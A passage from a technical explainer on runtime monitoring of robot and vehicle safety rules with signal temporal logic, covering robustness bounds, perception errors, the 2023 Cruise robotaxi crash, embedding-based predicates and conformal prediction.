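Without such a number, a monitor can allow for noise only by weakening the formula. Kvarnström and colleagues suggest replacing "the speed never exceeds the limit" with "the speed never exceeds the limit for longer than a given time", so that one bad reading doesn't cause an alarm. In the mug example, G F[0,1] *clear* would ignore a single wrong distance but also accept an arm that is too close at every other reading. Kvarnström and colleagues therefore also give a stricter version, which requires a period of normal readings each time after the speed exceeds the limit.

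### Bounds while the future is open

A monitor cannot compute the robustness of the whole trace until the run ends. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) instead compute lower and upper bounds on the final robustness during the run. The monitor uses the known margin for past readings and the smallest and largest possible margins for future ones. It then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to both bounds.

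In the mug task, the margin of *inside* is largest, at 9 cm, when the mug is in the centre of the tray. The margin of *clear* is smallest, at -21.5 cm, when the mug is in the centre of the laptop and would need to move 16.5 cm to get off. Suppose the arm's reach limits the smallest margin of *inside* to -60 cm and the largest margin of *clear* to 55 cm, and the task ends at t = 5.

| After t (s) | Bounds for (a), F[0,5] *inside* (cm) | Bounds for (b), G *clear* (cm) |
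|---|---|---|
| 0 | -26 to 9 | -21.5 to 15 |
| 1 | -18 to 9 | -21.5 to 7 |
| 2 | -9 to 9 | -21.5 to 2 |
| 3 | -3 to 9 | -21.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | -21.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 2 to 2 | 1 to 1 |

A formula is certain to be satisfied once its lower bound is positive, or violated once its upper bound is negative. Requirement (a) is decided at t = 4, one second before its deadline, while (b) remains undecided until the end. At t = 2, SpaTiaL calculates -9 cm for (a), which equals the lower bound, but the upper bound shows that the mug can still arrive in time.

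The bounds are wide because they ignore how objects move. After t = 4 the mug is 9 cm from the laptop, and a slow arm could not reach the centre of the laptop within a second. To tighten the bounds using that fact, the monitor would need a model of the motion and would have to predict future positions.

A monitor needs to remember only part of the run if all the formula's time windows are bounded. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) calculates how far into the future such a formula extends by adding up the upper limits of nested operators and taking the largest sum. For example, F[0,5] G[0,1] *inside* extends 5 + 1 = 6 seconds. For an "always" without a time limit, such as (b), the monitor only needs to store the smallest margin so far.

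Evaluating nested formulas often requires the minimum or maximum over a window that moves forward with every reading. Deshmukh and colleagues use an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that avoids searching the whole window each time. To find the smallest distance in the last three readings of the mug trace, the algorithm keeps a list of readings that could still be the minimum. When a reading arrives, it deletes every earlier one that is at least as large, because the newer reading stays in the window longer. It deletes 20 cm at t = 1, 12 cm at t = 2 and 7 cm at t = 3. It keeps the later readings of 9 and 15 cm, since either could become the minimum once the 6 cm reading leaves the window. After t = 5 the list is 6, 9, 15, and the first entry is the minimum. Each reading enters and leaves the list at most once, so the total work does not grow with the length of the window.

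Deshmukh and colleagues tested their monitor on simulations of car components and on an automatic grader for an online course. Stopping a simulation as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time in most experiments, and the monitor added less than 1%. A slow monitor matters more on a robot, where it delays the alarm, than in these simulations, where it only prolongs the wait.

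### SpaTiaL on recorded tasks

Pek and colleagues tested SpaTiaL's monitor on camera recordings of a person moving objects with printed markers, which software used to compute the objects' positions. In the block-pushing task with the passage, two red and two green blocks had to reach goal areas. At 7 seconds the person was pushing a red block towards its goal, but the robustness of the whole formula did not change, because "and" takes the minimum and the other red block was further from the goal.

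SpaTiaL also reports the value of each part of the formula, arranged as a tree. At about 12 seconds, the value for the green blocks changed as the person moved one of them. At 23 seconds the person moved the blue blocks, and the required passage moved with them because the formula refers to the blocks rather than to fixed coordinates. The value of the whole formula became positive at 50.1 seconds.

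Pek and colleagues used the pick-and-place recording to test "until" with the rule about the plate, the cookies and the orange. The person in the recording obeyed the rule, and the monitor accepted the run. They then changed the formula to require that the orange also be to the left of the cookies before the plate moved, and the monitor reported a violation on the same recording. This shows that the monitor can distinguish two similar rules, but two recordings are too few to show how often it would make mistakes.

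They also measured the average computing time per frame on a laptop with a 2 GHz processor:

| Recording | Frames per second | Time available per frame | Time used per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 30 | 33.3 ms | 32.12 ms |
| Pick-and-place | 30 | 33.3 ms | 71.15 ms |
| Block pushing | 10 | 100 ms | 12.7 ms |
| Pick-and-place | 10 | 100 ms | 16 ms |

At 30 frames a second, monitoring block pushing left about 1 ms per frame for other computation. Monitoring pick-and-place took more than twice the available time. The pick-and-place recording lasts 35 seconds, so a monitor that processed every frame would need about 75 seconds and deliver its last verdict 40 seconds late. Pek and colleagues describe SpaTiaL's monitoring as real-time. These figures support that description at 10 frames a second, but not for pick-and-place at 30.

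The time per frame also fell when there were fewer frames, by a factor of more than four for pick-and-place. This suggests that the work for each frame still depended on how many earlier frames the monitor had to process. SpaTiaL stores intermediate results and can use a sliding window to limit this work.

### Units and history

A single minimum can mix units, such as centimetres of distance and a unitless tilt margin. Dividing each margin by the accuracy of its sensor makes them comparable. Suppose the mug tilts by 10 degrees at t = 3, and the sensors are accurate to 0.5 cm for distance and 2 degrees for tilt. The mug is then 2 sensor errors from breaking the distance rule and almost 5 from breaking the tilt rule, which allows about 20 degrees. The distance margin is now the smaller of the two, as it should be. Scaling never changes the sign of the minimum, so the verdict stays the same.

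The minimum also hides what happens after the worst violation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that has to keep its speed below 10. The vehicle passes the limit at time 20, exceeds it by 5 at time 30, drops below it at time 35, and is too fast again between times 40 and 45. The upper bound on the robustness falls to -5 at time 30 and stays there, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second violation. This result is correct for "always", since one violation makes the formula false, but a driver can't use it to find out whether the car is too fast now.

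One remedy is to restart the monitor after each violation, which separates the two episodes but still doesn't show the speed improving within an episode. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate whether each moment contributes to a violation or to satisfaction, and how far it is from doing so. For G *clear*, this distance is the current margin, so it rises again as soon as the mug moves away from the laptop. The calculation is more useful for nested formulas, where the current reading may affect several overlapping windows. In their experiments, it did not take significantly longer than ordinary monitoring, and the ordinary verdict can be recovered from its results.

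### Gradients and Differentiable SpaTiaL

Planning and training software also uses robustness as a target, adjusting a path step by step to raise its value. This requires the gradient, which measures how much the value would change if each position changed slightly. With an exact minimum, only one reading affects the value. The robustness of (b) depends on the distance at t = 3, so moving the mug slightly at t = 2 makes no difference, even though the margin there is only 1 cm larger.

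Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. For values x₁ to xₙ, the smooth maximum is

τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(xₙ/τ))

The smooth minimum is the negative of the smooth maximum of the negated values. The parameter τ sets the amount of smoothing. With τ = 1 cm, the smooth robustness of (b) is 0.65 cm instead of 1 cm. The reading at t = 3 has 70% of the influence, the reading at t = 2 has 26%, and the other readings share the rest. With τ = 0.1 cm, the result is almost exactly 1 cm again, but nearly all the influence returns to the reading at t = 3.

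The smooth minimum is never larger than the exact one, so it doesn't overestimate robustness for "and" and "always". Luo and colleagues prove that directional relations such as "left of" inherit this property. For "inside", "far from" and several others, they prove that any overestimate is bounded, and that the bound shrinks to zero as smoothing decreases and the outlines are sampled more densely. Their theorem covers only spatial relations. The smooth maximum is never smaller than the exact one, so it can overestimate robustness for "eventually". If the mug gets within 0.5 cm of being inside the tray at two readings and never closer, F *inside* fails by 0.5 cm, but with τ = 1 cm the smooth value is positive, at least 0.19 cm. The error is much smaller at their setting of τ = 0.01, but a monitor should still use exact robustness for its verdict, and the smooth version should be used only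 for training.

The geometric calculations also need smoothing, because the original SpaTiaL uses a geometry library that does not supply gradients. Luo and colleagues compute the penetration depth by projecting two shapes onto several directions and taking the smallest overlap. For the mug and the tray at t = 3, the projections overlap by 5 cm along x and 8 cm along y, so the depth is 5 cm, as before. When one shape lies entirely over another, however, the printed formula returns the width of the smaller shape. It gives a mug on the laptop a depth of 8 cm both near the edge and in the centre, where the true depth is 16.5 cm. This term then gives an optimiser almost no indication of which way to move the mug.

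In one example from Luo and colleagues, software started from a path that violated a formula like "always far from the obstacles and eventually inside the goal". It first removed the collisions, then adjusted the distances, and finally moved the end of the path into the goal. The process sometimes stalled when all points of the path received nearly the same correction, and small random changes got it moving again. In another example, the method learned safety margins from 30 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task. Luo and colleagues also compared their geometry with a standard library on random pairs of shapes and found good agreement. They report neither planning success rates nor monitoring times, so it is unclear whether the tensor-based version would also solve SpaTiaL's speed problem at 30 frames a second.

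### What happens between two readings

The robustness of a recorded trace describes the recorded moments. Between readings, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that each value stays constant. On the mug trace, this assumption keeps the distance at 7 cm for the whole second between t = 2 and t = 3.

Suppose the distance between mug and laptop can change by at most 10 cm per second. Starting from 7 cm at t = 2, the mug could approach for 0.55 seconds, reach 1.5 cm, and move away again to arrive at 6 cm at t = 3. In general, for readings d₁ and d₂ taken Δ seconds apart and a greatest rate of change v, the smallest possible distance in between is

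(d₁ + d₂ - vΔ) / 2

Three of the five gaps in the mug trace allow a distance below 5 cm.

By the same calculation, if every reading exceeds the 5 cm limit by at least vΔ/2, the distance cannot drop below 5 cm between readings. In *Robust sampling for MITL specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas develop the general idea for a logic with time windows. They combine robustness computed on the samples with conditions on how the signal can change to draw conclusions about the signal in continuous time.

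| Readings per second | Margin needed at every reading (cm) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.17 |

With one reading a second, the mug would have to be at least 10 cm from the laptop at every reading, but with ten readings a second, 6 cm would be enough. Processing 10 frames a second instead of 30 gives SpaTiaL time to keep up but triples the margin needed. The argument also depends on v being correct. If somebody knocks the laptop towards the mug at 50 cm per second, the margins in the table are too small.

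This method doesn't help with predicates that lack a meaningful margin. For example, the gripper could open and close again between t = 1 and t = 2 without changing the trace. To rule that out, the monitor needs more frequent readings, a measured finger width with a known limit on how fast it can change, or a log in which the gripper's controller records every command.

### Software

SpaTiaL is available as an open-source Python package under the MIT licence. It reads formulas, represents objects as sets of convex polygons, computes robustness and builds automata for planning. Luo and colleagues have published the code of Differentiable SpaTiaL, which runs on graphics processors and can evaluate many paths at once. They list support for three-dimensional meshes as future work. STLCG++ (2025) also computes gradients for STL but doesn't include object geometry, so its users must supply the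 margins themselves.

Other open tools work more closely with the software that runs on a robot. RTAMT is a library that computes STL robustness online and connects to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for passing data between a robot's programs. NASA's Copilot turns a specification into monitoring code in C for small onboard computers. Neither includes SpaTiaL's object relations, so an engineer would have to compute distances and containment separately.

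Any monitoring tool is worth testing first on a short trace with known answers, because published definitions contain errors. On the mug trace, "(a) and (b)" must give 1 cm, but the rule for "and" that Bozkurt and colleagues print takes the maximum and would give 2 cm. Testing "*clear* U *inside*" would reveal the swapped arguments in SpaTiaL's printed rule for "until".

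## Truth values that come from learned perception

A monitor does not check whether its trace is accurate. On a robot with a camera, the trace usually comes from a learned detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to name and locate objects. The trace's rows therefore contain estimates, and "the formula holds" can mean either that it holds of the estimated states, which a monitor can compute, or that it holds of the world, meaning the true states at the same moments. The laptop's owner cares about the world. A "satisfied" verdict is sound if the formula holds of the world whenever the monitor gives that verdict. Better algorithms for evaluating formulas do not correct errors in the estimates, so even a faultless algorithm can return a verdict that is false of the world.

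### A position error of 2 cm

Suppose the camera locates the laptop and the tray exactly but may place the mug up to 2 cm from its true position, in any direction. At t = 3 the measured distance between mug and laptop is 6 cm, so the true distance is between 4 and 8 cm. The true margin of *clear* is between -1 and 3 cm, so the measured margin of 1 cm is no longer enough to conclude that requirement (b) holds.

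SpaTiaL's enlarged footprints can allow for this. With the mug enlarged by 2 cm on every side, the margins are:

| t (s) | Measured distance (cm) | Possible true distance (cm) | Margin of *clear*, enlarged mug (cm) | Margin of *inside*, enlarged mug (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 to 22 | 13 | -28 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 to 14 | 5 | -20 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 to 9 | 0 | -11 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 8 | -1 | -5 |
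| 4 | 9 | 7 to 11 | 2 | -1 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 to 17 | 8 | 0 |

The true mug always lies within the enlarged one. If the enlarged mug stays at least 5 cm from the laptop, the true mug does too. If the tray contains the enlarged mug, it also contains the true one. A "satisfied" verdict for any of the three requirements is therefore sound again.

The drawback is an alarm at t = 3, which is false if the 6 cm reading was correct. The monitor now raises an alarm for every reading below 7 cm, and such a reading can occur when the true distance is almost 9 cm. It also confirms (a) and (c) one second later than before, at t = 5, because the enlarged mug is not inside the tray at t = 4.

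At t = 3 the monitor could also report "unknown", as it should for a hidden mug, and the arm could slow down or take another picture instead of stopping.

### Missing, swapped and invented objects

Enlarging footprints requires a bound on the error, and some detector errors have no useful bound.

If the detector misses the laptop, there is no footprint to enlarge or distance to compute. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic can express a rule about every laptop in the image, but such a rule holds automatically when none is detected.

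When a tracker swaps the labels of two objects, its position error is as large as the distance between them. If a second, identical mug is 30 cm away, a swap puts the first mug 30 cm from its true position. Enlarging the mug's footprint by 30 cm on every side to allow for this would make it 68 cm wide. That footprint could never fit in a tray 30 cm wide, so the monitor could never confirm (a).

A detector may also mistake a reflection in a polished tray for the mug, which makes F *inside* true while the real mug is still in the gripper. If it falsely detects a laptop next to the arm's path, the arm stops unnecessarily.

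### Errors that last

Averaging over several frames reduces only errors that change from frame to frame. Suppose each distance reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the errors are independent, the average of 30 readings has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 cm. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.4 cm, and more frames hardly reduce it. A camera mounted 2 cm out of place can produce the same 2 cm error in every frame, which averaging does not reduce at all.

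The same applies to missed objects. A detector that misses the laptop because of glare on its lid will probably miss it again a thirtieth of a second later, because the next image is almost identical. If the detector instead missed the laptop in 10% of frames independently, three misses in a row would have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the monitor could safely ignore most short gaps.

A detector's accuracy per frame is a poor guide to how often a monitor's verdicts are right, even when the detector's errors are independent. Five seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 150 frames. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting *clear* as false in each frame, the probability of at least one such error is 1 - 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. One error is enough to make the monitor report G *clear* as false for the whole run.

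### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the state's utilities regulator. A partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent is attached to it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both. Times are in seconds from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian:

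| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| -38.3 | The taxi starts tracking the pedestrian |
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| -2.0 | The taxi loses her track, which returns only intermittently |
| -0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| -0.25 | The taxi sends a braking command because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the taxi registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
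| 1.83 | The taxi moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The software located the impact using its track of the pedestrian from just before contact. At that moment, the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses, detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and the software had the taxi pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and might have stayed there if a lane edge had not been mislabelled on its map.

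Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. Koopman classifies the problem as a functional insufficiency, in which a system works as designed but is inadequate for the situation.

A monitor that relied on the same estimates would have missed the error. If it had checked the rule "after a frontal impact with a person, the taxi stays where it is", the rule would have held vacuously throughout, because the estimated states included no frontal impact. The taxi actually broke the rule 1.83 seconds after impact.

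Cruise's software was more cautious about what the taxi had hit than about where the impact occurred. It treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response, so Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the pull-over. To locate the impact, the software relied on a track with inconsistent detections. A similarly cautious default would have been to treat an impact as frontal unless the sensor data ruled that out.

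Further images did not correct the mistake either. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi made its final stop because it detected that its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others. Without that signal, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This is a good reason to give a monitor some signals that do not pass through the object detector.

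Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. Under this rule, a value of "unknown" would be enough to keep the car still. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote operator. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds, but the taxi had begun to move a twentieth of a second after stopping.

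The estimates were also late. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided contact if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent the command about half a second later than that. Exponent judges that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, although an attentive one would not have kept driving afterwards.

Cruise commissioned both analyses, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light. The details about the wrong track and the visible legs are fairly credible because they count against Cruise. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, as recorded by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

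### Predicates from reference images

Engineers can also write specifications without named objects and coordinates. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that separate detectors add errors, and that engineers may have to extend the detectors whenever a specification mentions a new concept. Their Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) instead works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from images. Ideally, similar scenes get similar lists.

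To define a predicate, the user supplies reference images, which the encoder turns into target embeddings. The user also chooses a distance function d and a threshold ε. For the embedding z of the current image, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest target g:

δ(z) = min d(z, g)

The predicate holds if δ(z) ≤ ε, and its margin is ε - δ(z). The user can negate the predicate to specify a concept to avoid. A predicate can also use the largest distance instead of the smallest, or require the distance to exceed the threshold.

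In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped. Four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from these images. Subtracting each distance from the threshold of 0.409 gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and -0.018. "Always not grasped" therefore fails at the fourth frame, where the margin is negative and the gripper has taken hold of the object. The temporal operators work as in LTL, and after every frame the monitor evaluates the trace so far as if it were complete.

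For the mug task, photographs of coffee on a table could define "spilled", which cannot be defined from the columns of the mug trace. Embeddings are less suited to the 5 cm rule because the distances between them have no unit of length. Those distances can also change with the lighting or the position of the arm, even if the mug does not move.

Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if, after every step of every run, it gives the same verdict as a monitor with access to the true states. They do not prove that ETL monitors meet this definition. A monitor that uses only images cannot be semantically correct if two situations look identical but differ in the predicate's truth value. For example, a full mug and an empty one can produce the same image from the side and hence the same embedding, so every threshold gives them the same truth value. Kapoor and colleagues therefore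 measure how closely the ETL monitor's verdicts agree with those of the monitor that uses the true states.

### Choosing the threshold

Their measures are recall, precision and F1. A predicate holds in some frames, and recall is the share of those frames in which the monitor detects it. Precision is the share of the monitor's detections that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

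One way to set the threshold is to choose the value with the best F1 on labelled recordings. Another is conformal prediction, which turns errors on past data into a bound for new data of the same kind. For each labelled run, the software records the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate truly holds. With 40 runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these values. The monitor is then guaranteed at least a 90% chance of detecting every frame in which the predicate holds during a new run.

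Kapoor and colleagues tested both methods on images of a simulated car that drives towards goals in the corners of a square. For "the car is at goal A", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. They describe this as a safety-oriented choice, but whether higher recall is safer depends on the formula. In "eventually at goal A", a false detection makes the monitor report success too early, so raising recall while lowering precision makes a "satisfied" verdict less trustworthy. High recall is the cautious choice for "near the obstacle", which the car has to avoid, but there the conformal threshold slightly lowered recall, from 0.94 to 0.92.

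The monitor's output for goal A matched the simulator in 98.6% of frames. Together with the precision and recall, this implies that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always output "not there" would have matched in about 95%. The F1 score of 0.85 is more informative.

In three simulated manipulation tasks, ETL averaged 0.817 with the best-F1 threshold and 0.789 with the conformal threshold. The better of the two comparison methods averaged 0.790.

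### ETL on real robot data

Kapoor and colleagues also used real scenes, taken from five recordings in DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation data. They divided each recording into two to four phases and compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, which had to judge whether each phase was complete.

| | ETL | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 | 0.813 | 0.390 |
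| Mean agreement with the labels | 94.0% | 56.7% |
| Order of phases correct | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The results suggest that embeddings can separate the phases of a real task. The comparison between ETL and the language model is weak, because it used only five recordings, ETL's encoder had been trained on DROID data, and the language model was two years old and had only two billion parameters. Even so, the language model scored higher than ETL on the recording with four phases (0.585 to 0.531).

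In a further test on 15 recordings of a robot grasping and then releasing an object, ETL recognised the order every time. However, its "released" predicate had a recall of 1.000, a precision of only 0.162 and an agreement of 16.3%, which implies that the monitor labelled practically every frame "released". Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The formula requires only a "holding" frame with a "released" frame somewhere after it. The perfect score for order is therefore very weak evidence, because almost any detection of "holding" would have satisfied the formula.

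The tests measure only how well a monitor agrees with the labels. In the car simulation, the labels come from the true state. For DROID, Kapoor and colleagues derived them from the gripper's position or, where that was not enough, annotated the videos themselves. The position rule labels a gripper that has closed on air as "holding", so a monitor could match these labels perfectly and still be wrong about whether the gripper is holding anything. The conformal guarantee is also relative to the labels, and it bounds only the recall of a single predicate, not its precision or the value of a whole formula.

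### One calibration for many formulas

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, certify whole formulas. They still write the formulas in terms of physical quantities such as distance and speed, and train a network to estimate the margins from images. The monitor subtracts an allowance for the network's error and reports a lower bound on the formula's true robustness. The verdict is "safe" if the bound is positive and "uncertain" if it is negative.

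Their formulas use past-time STL, whose operators refer only to the present and past. At t = 3 in the mug trace, "always *clear* during the last 2 seconds" has the value 1 cm, the smallest of 7, 2 and 1 cm. The value never depends on the future, so only the perception is uncertain.

The engineer first fixes a dictionary of temporal atoms, each of which applies "always" or "at some point" to one predicate over one past window. Seven predicates, five windows and two operators give 70 atoms. The family consists of every formula built from these atoms with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues call the atoms' 70 robustness values the semantic basis. They prove that any representation from which a monitor can evaluate the whole family must contain this information, since each atom is a formula in the family.

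A small example shows why one calibration is enough. Suppose the network estimates 3 cm for "always *clear* during the last 2 seconds" and 1.5 cm for "*inside* at some point during the last 2 seconds". Subtracting an allowance of 2 cm from each gives lower bounds of 1 cm and -0.5 cm. Joining the atoms with "and" takes the minimum, -0.5 cm, so the verdict is "uncertain", while "or" takes the maximum, 1 cm, so the verdict is "safe". A minimum or maximum cannot rise when its inputs fall, so if both lower bounds are correct, both results are too. The owner can therefore switch between the formulas without collecting new images or retraining the network. The family excludes negation because it would turn a lower bound into an upper bound, so an engineer who needs "not *inside*" has to add it as a separate predicate.

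Hoxha and colleagues prove two versions of the guarantee, both for new episodes of the same kind as the calibration episodes. In the first, the bounds for all formulas in the family are correct at one randomly chosen moment of an episode, with a probability of at least 90% in their experiments. The second uses a larger allowance, and the bounds are correct at every moment of the episode with the same probability.

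They also built a rolling monitor, which estimates only the seven current margins and stores them. This is easier to learn, but over a long window its allowance must cover the worst of many separate errors. In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, the allowance for "always clear in front" grew from 0.21 over the last step to 2.25 over the last 16. For the monitor that estimates the atoms directly, it grew only from 0.33 to 0.56. Each published allowance covers one formula. The software can compute these allowances from stored calibration errors, but an allowance covering the whole family at once would be at least as large.

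A second experiment used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One safety requirement, over a window of four steps, truly held at 96% of moments:

| Guarantee | Monitor | Moments certified safe | Unsafe moments wrongly certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random moment | Semantic basis | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| One random moment | Rolling | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Whole episode | Semantic basis | 52.0% | 0% |
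| Whole episode | Rolling | 46.1% | 0% |

In the first row, the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. This is consistent with the 90% guarantee, because unsafe moments made up only 4% of all moments and the false certificates about 1.3%. But the guarantee does not mean that the monitor detects 90% of dangers. The whole-episode version made no such errors in this test, but it left about half of all moments uncertain. It never certified a combination of three requirements that actually held at 34% of moments.

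In the simulated crossing, the labels come from the simulator's full state. For the Waymo data, they come from the recorded positions of vehicles and other road users. The monitor receives 64-by-64-pixel overhead pictures that Hoxha and colleagues drew from the motion data, not camera images. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can recover margins from a clean drawing of real traffic. A pedestrian missing from the record would be missing from both the drawing and the label, and the monitor's verdict would count as correct.

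## Predicting a violation before it happens

To prevent a violation, a monitor has to raise its alarm early enough for the robot to react. Suppose the mug approaches the laptop at 10 cm per second and the arm needs half a second to react. The mug covers 5 cm in that time, so the alarm has to come when the mug is 10 cm away for the arm to keep requirement (b). But a monitor with a fixed limit of 10 cm would also raise an alarm at t = 2, 3 and 4 in the mug trace, although nothing went wrong. A predictive monitor can avoid some of these false alarms by forecasting where the mug will go.

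### From a forecast to a bound

A program predicts the rest of the trace from the states so far, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the observed and predicted states together. At t = 1, the monitor has recorded distances of 20 and 12 cm. If the program predicts that the mug will pass the laptop at 8 cm, the predicted robustness of (b) is 8 - 5 = 3 cm. This is far more precise than the bounds that allow for every position within the arm's reach, which run from -21.5 to 7 cm, but the prediction may be wrong.

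Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, bound the forecast's error with conformal prediction. They define the error as predicted robustness minus true robustness, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

To obtain the bound, an engineer collects K calibration runs that played no part in training the predictor. For each run, the predictor makes a forecast from the same time step, here t = 1, and the engineer records the error once the run is over. The new run also has an error, which nobody knows yet. If all K + 1 runs come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 errors. The chance that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(K + 1), and in that case it is no larger than the p-th smallest calibration error. To allow a failure rate of at most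 δ, p/(K + 1) must be at least 1 - δ, which gives

p = (K + 1)(1 - δ), rounded up

The error bound C is the p-th smallest calibration error. With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

With only 18 runs, p is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but 18 runs give only 18 errors. The new error exceeds all 18 others with a probability of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is more than the allowed 5%. Nineteen runs are just enough, and C is then the largest of their errors. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

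This derivation requires no assumptions about the quality of the predictor or the shape of the error distribution. A poor predictor produces a larger C.

Suppose C is 2 cm. The lower bound on the robustness of (b) is then 3 - 2 = 1 cm, which is positive, so the monitor certifies that (b) will hold. In the actual trace, the smallest distance is 6 cm and the robustness is 1 cm, equal to the lower bound. The forecast overestimated the robustness by 2 cm.

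If the predicted minimum distance were 6.5 cm, the lower bound would be -0.5 cm and the monitor could not certify (b). The forecast itself would still satisfy the requirement, so the negative bound doesn't make a violation likely. To announce a violation with the same confidence, the monitor would need another bound, on how much the forecast can underestimate the distance.

### Calibrating the robustness or the states

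Lindemann and colleagues call the method above direct because it calibrates the error in the robustness itself. Their indirect method calibrates the error in the predicted state at each future step, then computes the worst robustness that these errors allow.

For the mug, the result might look like this:

| t (s) | Predicted distance (cm) | Bound on the mug's position error (cm) | Smallest possible distance (cm) |
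|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Moving the mug by 3.5 cm changes its distance from the laptop by at most 3.5 cm, so the monitor can subtract the position error from the predicted distance. The smallest result is 4.5 cm, which gives (b) a lower bound of -0.5 cm. The indirect method therefore cannot certify a run that the direct method certified. However, it does identify t = 3 as the critical moment, which would help a planner choose a different path.

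The indirect method is more conservative partly because all four position bounds must hold at once. If each fails with a probability of at most δ/4, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, each bound can have a failure probability of at most 1.25%, which requires at least 79 calibration runs instead of 19. A forecast over 200 steps would require at least 3,999 runs.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or 2 seconds. They had 5,680 calibration runs and set δ to 0.05. The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested the direct method on a simulated car in a long left turn, where 200 calibration runs were too few for the indirect method. Two neural-network controllers drove the car, and each had to meet two requirements:

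| Requirement | Controller | Bound held | Certified, but requirement violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre | imitation learning | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre | control barrier function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Return towards the centre after drifting | imitation learning | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Return towards the centre after drifting | control barrier function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

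The result of 92 is below the target of 95, but a shortfall of that size can easily occur by chance in 100 runs. The low numbers in the last column are harder to interpret. Lindemann and colleagues count the runs for which "if the monitor certifies the run, the requirement holds" is true. That statement is true of every run the monitor does not certify, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100 out of 100.

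The predictor forecasts states and does not depend on the formula, so for each controller the same trained network was used for both requirements. If the formula changes, the direct method only requires recalculating C from the stored calibration runs.

### What the 95% refers to

If an engineer repeatedly drew 99 calibration runs and one new run from the same source, and recomputed C each time, the new run's error would be no larger than C in at least 95% of the repetitions. Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage.

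An engineer normally calibrates once and keeps the resulting C, so the share of later runs in which it holds may be above or below 95%. The difference is typically about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration runs, and about 0.3 with the 5,680 runs of the F-16 experiment.

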